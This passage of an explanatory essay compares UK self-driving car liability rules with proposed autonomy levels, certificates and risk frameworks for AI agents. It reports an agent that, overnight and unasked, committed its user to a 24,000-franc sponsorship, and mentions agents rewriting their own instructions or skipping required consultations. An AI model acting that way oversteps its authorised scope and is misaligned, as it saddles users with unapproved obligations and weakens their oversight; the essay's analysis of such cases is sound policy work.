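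During the transition period she is still protected, because the car is supposed to keep driving safely and legally until the period ends. If she takes the wheel early, she becomes the driver, but she isn't liable for a crash that results from something the car did beforehand, as long as she drove as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver. For example, she might have grabbed the wheel a second before an unavoidable impact.

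Once the period ends, she loses this protection, even if she is still typing. The law then treats her as a driver and judges what she actually did. The one exception is a crash that happens because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, for instance by driving on when it should have stopped. To rely on that exception, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But if she claims the period had not ended, she has to prove it, so a reliable record of when the car made its demand could decide the case.

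The owner of the van does not have to wait for any of this to get compensation. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer directly compensates victims of a car that was driving itself, so they need not prove that anyone was at fault, according to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project*. Soder and colleagues add that the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

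British courts have had little chance to apply these rules. The section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that defines the user-in-charge was not in force at Royal Assent, and the official online text still marks some of the Act's provisions as not yet in force.

### Five levels of liability

*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, used the Act as a case study for a scale of agent autonomy. Their later brief sets out five levels, based on how broad an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and outside systems it can reach.

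The scale is meant for tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever harmed them, even without a contract. A court usually asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. Knowing an agent's level would help a court work out how much its user could have done to prevent the harm. As a rule of thumb, Soder and colleagues expect liability to fall on users at Levels 1 to 3 and to move away from them at Levels 4 and 5. The brief's summary says this shift starts at Level 3, so the brief is unclear about that level.

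Suppose the keeper's assistant answers the lawyer's letter about the fall on the stairs but mistakenly attaches a file with another guest's medical details, and that guest claims compensation.

| When the harm happens | The car hits the van: who answers for the driving? | The assistant sends the file: who is liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | The company | The keeper at Levels 1 to 3, mainly the developer at Levels 4 and 5 |
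| While she still has time to respond | The company, unless she takes over and drives badly | The scale sets no period for responding |
| After that time | The keeper, unless the car deals unsafely with her silence | The keeper, if she was able and required to step in |

The comparison is inexact because the Act's rules on offences are criminal law, while the scale is about compensation. But it shows that the Act divides responsibility by time, while the scale divides it mainly by type of agent. Soder and colleagues suggest that a prompt from an agent could return responsibility to its user, but they leave open what would count as the equivalent of a car's alert. A message sent while the user is asleep would hardly be fair warning. An assistant can usually wait, so a sensible rule might require it to do nothing until the user answers and never to treat silence as consent.

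If less control always meant less liability, users would have a reason to choose the most autonomous agent and stop paying attention. Soder and colleagues therefore want users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it. This responsibility matters more for agents than for cars, because no authority has to approve an agent before people use it.

They also hope that stricter standards at Level 5 would lead developers to build agents at Levels 3 and 4, where users approve actions such as payments. That could work, but a developer could also add an approval button that people click without reading, which would pass liability to users without making the agent safer. A court would need to ask whether the user had enough time and information to make a real decision.

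### Finding the step that went wrong

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, classifies stages of an interaction, rather than whole agents, into three kinds. In the first, a person controls each step and the AI is only a tool. In the second, the person and the AI work to a common plan. In the third, called "autonomous drift", an agent changes its course or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user.

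Yao takes one example from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

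Contacting people was part of the job Heyneman had given the agent, but agreeing to a large sponsorship arguably wasn't. The agent may have stayed at the same autonomy level all night, so its level would not show a court where it exceeded its authorised scope. Yao would look for that step in the interaction log. If Heyneman had seen and approved the sponsorship proposal, he would be much more clearly responsible. Yao also proposes requiring developers to build agents that check their constraints, are open about what they don't know, confirm important points with the user and keep usable logs.

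A California law, AB 316, makes it even harder to use an agent's level of autonomy as an excuse. Yao reports that people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The British system does protect the user of a car that was driving itself, but a company has agreed in advance to answer for the car. No company had agreed to answer for Heyneman's agent, so if its autonomy had excused the user, there might have been nobody to answer for the promise.

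### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" but does not number or define any levels. According to the explanation that Cihon and colleagues quote, the phrase means that systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to work without human intervention. That description could fit both a simple AI program that sorts the keeper's mail and an agent that runs her whole business.

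The Act mostly bases its duties on factors other than autonomy. Soder and colleagues explain that it treats certain uses, such as hiring, as high-risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which use capability or computing power as a sign of wider danger. An assistant that ranks job applicants for the keeper would therefore generally face stricter rules than one that answers guests, even if she checked every ranking and never looked at the replies. Soder and colleagues prefer autonomy as a basis because it accounts for how much control the user has, though they admit it is harder to measure.

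Liu and colleagues point out that US guidance on how banks should manage model risk explicitly excludes agentic AI.

### Certificates for agents

A law that did refer to autonomy levels would need someone to determine each agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue them, and it could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

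1. The developer gives the outside body a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
2. The body runs its own private tests to check those claims.
3. If the agent passes, the developer receives a certificate for that level. If not, the body asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both.

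The level would also guide what developers examine. For an agent at Feng L2 or L3, they might concentrate on the parts that decide when to consult the user. For an agent at L4 or L5, they might concentrate on long-term planning. Other agents could read the certificate too, which would help people combine agents into teams. A team of only L1 agents would make little progress, because all of them would be waiting for instructions.

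It is difficult to prove that an agent never exceeds a level. Suppose an agent skips a required consultation once in every 1,000 situations. A tester who tried 200 situations would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all:

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

A scaffold that blocks every payment until the user approves it is better evidence, but software can enforce much less of what an agent at L3 is supposed to do. The test Feng and colleagues suggest for an agent's level does not help either, because it measures how little help the agent needs, not whether it involves the user as it should.

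A certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, could invalidate it. The developer would then have to apply again, though the certifying body could handle minor changes faster.

### How companies might use levels

Companies can adopt autonomy levels without a law requiring them. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (January 2026), Reavis proposed six levels for members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association he runs. He offered them for discussion and was unsure whether they were worth developing, so they are not an Alliance standard.

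| Reavis level | What the agent may do | Who might approve its use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give information only | Not specified |
| 1 | Act after a person approves each action | The business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | A manager and the security team |
| 3 | Act within set boundaries and ask beyond them | A formal review board |
| 4 | Act widely while people watch for anomalies | Senior executives |
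| 5 | Set its own goals | Nobody yet: he considers it unsuitable for companies |

Checks would become more frequent too, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4.

Reavis Level 3 requires less of an agent than the competence reading of Mirsky L3. Its boundaries are rules that software can check, such as a spending limit of $1,000 or a ban on touching live systems. Checking them, like checking a car's operational design domain, does not require a general self-assessment. Reavis insists that software enforce the boundaries, because a written policy gives little protection if the agent still has access to the live system. The keeper could easily set such a boundary for refunds, but not for letters with legal consequences.

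The TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues, published in July 2026, uses Feng's levels as one input to a risk rating. Feng L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. Low-risk agents need documentation and logs, for example. Medium-risk agents might also need a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk agents might need outside validation and board approval.

However, the autonomy level seldom decides the risk rating. L5 always means high risk, but the other levels matter only in borderline cases between low and medium. One of the framework's examples, an assistant that only advises people (Feng L1 or L2), still counts as high-risk because it works with regulated data such as medical or financial records. This is sensible, since an agent with little freedom can still leak a patient's file.

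Another of its examples shows how much an agent's rating depends on who does the scoring. The framework gives the highest risk score to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, and a single such score makes an agent high-risk. Yet its sample agent for purchases and payments gets the lowest score for this authority, which is meant for systems that only read or advise, and is rated medium-risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently.

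### When one setting changes the level

The level of a car's feature stays the same until the manufacturer redesigns it, but a programmer can change an agent's level in a second, for example by switching Claude Code to automatic approval. An agent with ten tools, each of which the user can set to "blocked", "ask first" or "allowed", has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, as the OpenClaw agents could, might invalidate its own certificate by doing so.

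One answer is to certify a configuration and lock it. A certifying body could not test all 59,049 configurations, but it could examine the most permissive one that users can select and let them tighten it. This would not always work, because blocking the tool the agent uses to contact its user would leave it unable to ask for help.

The British Act is a possible model for how to treat people when a configuration changes. Under the Act, there is a public register of authorisations, and the government must reduce the chance that people unknowingly use a car outside its authorisation. Users keep their protection if they could not reasonably have known that the government had suspended the authorisation, but they lose it if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself outside the authorised conditions. By analogy, the keeper would not be liable just because an update had removed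 an approval step overnight, but she might be if she had disabled the step herself.

Liu and colleagues take a lighter approach and ask companies to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or use change. They accept that each assessment is a snapshot and may miss gradual changes. Reavis suggests letting an agent's level change with circumstances, so that one normally at Level 3 would drop to Level 1 during a security incident or if it behaved strangely. This would require a monitoring system to detect the strange behaviour, but would not rely on the agent to recognise it.

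Reavis also asks whether an agent should have a single level, since it might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. Grading each action separately would return to the original purpose of the 1978 list, which applied to one decision at a time. The keeper could let her assistant confirm bookings without her approval, send refunds of up to 100 euros, and draft but not send replies to lawyers. A new tool would need its own grade, but the existing grades could often stay the same.

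Separate grades can still fail to account for the combined effect of actions. An assistant allowed to make refunds of up to 100 euros without asking could pay the same fraudster 50 times in one night without exceeding its limit. The keeper would also need to limit the total, and someone would have to check whether a new tool gave the assistant another way to send money.
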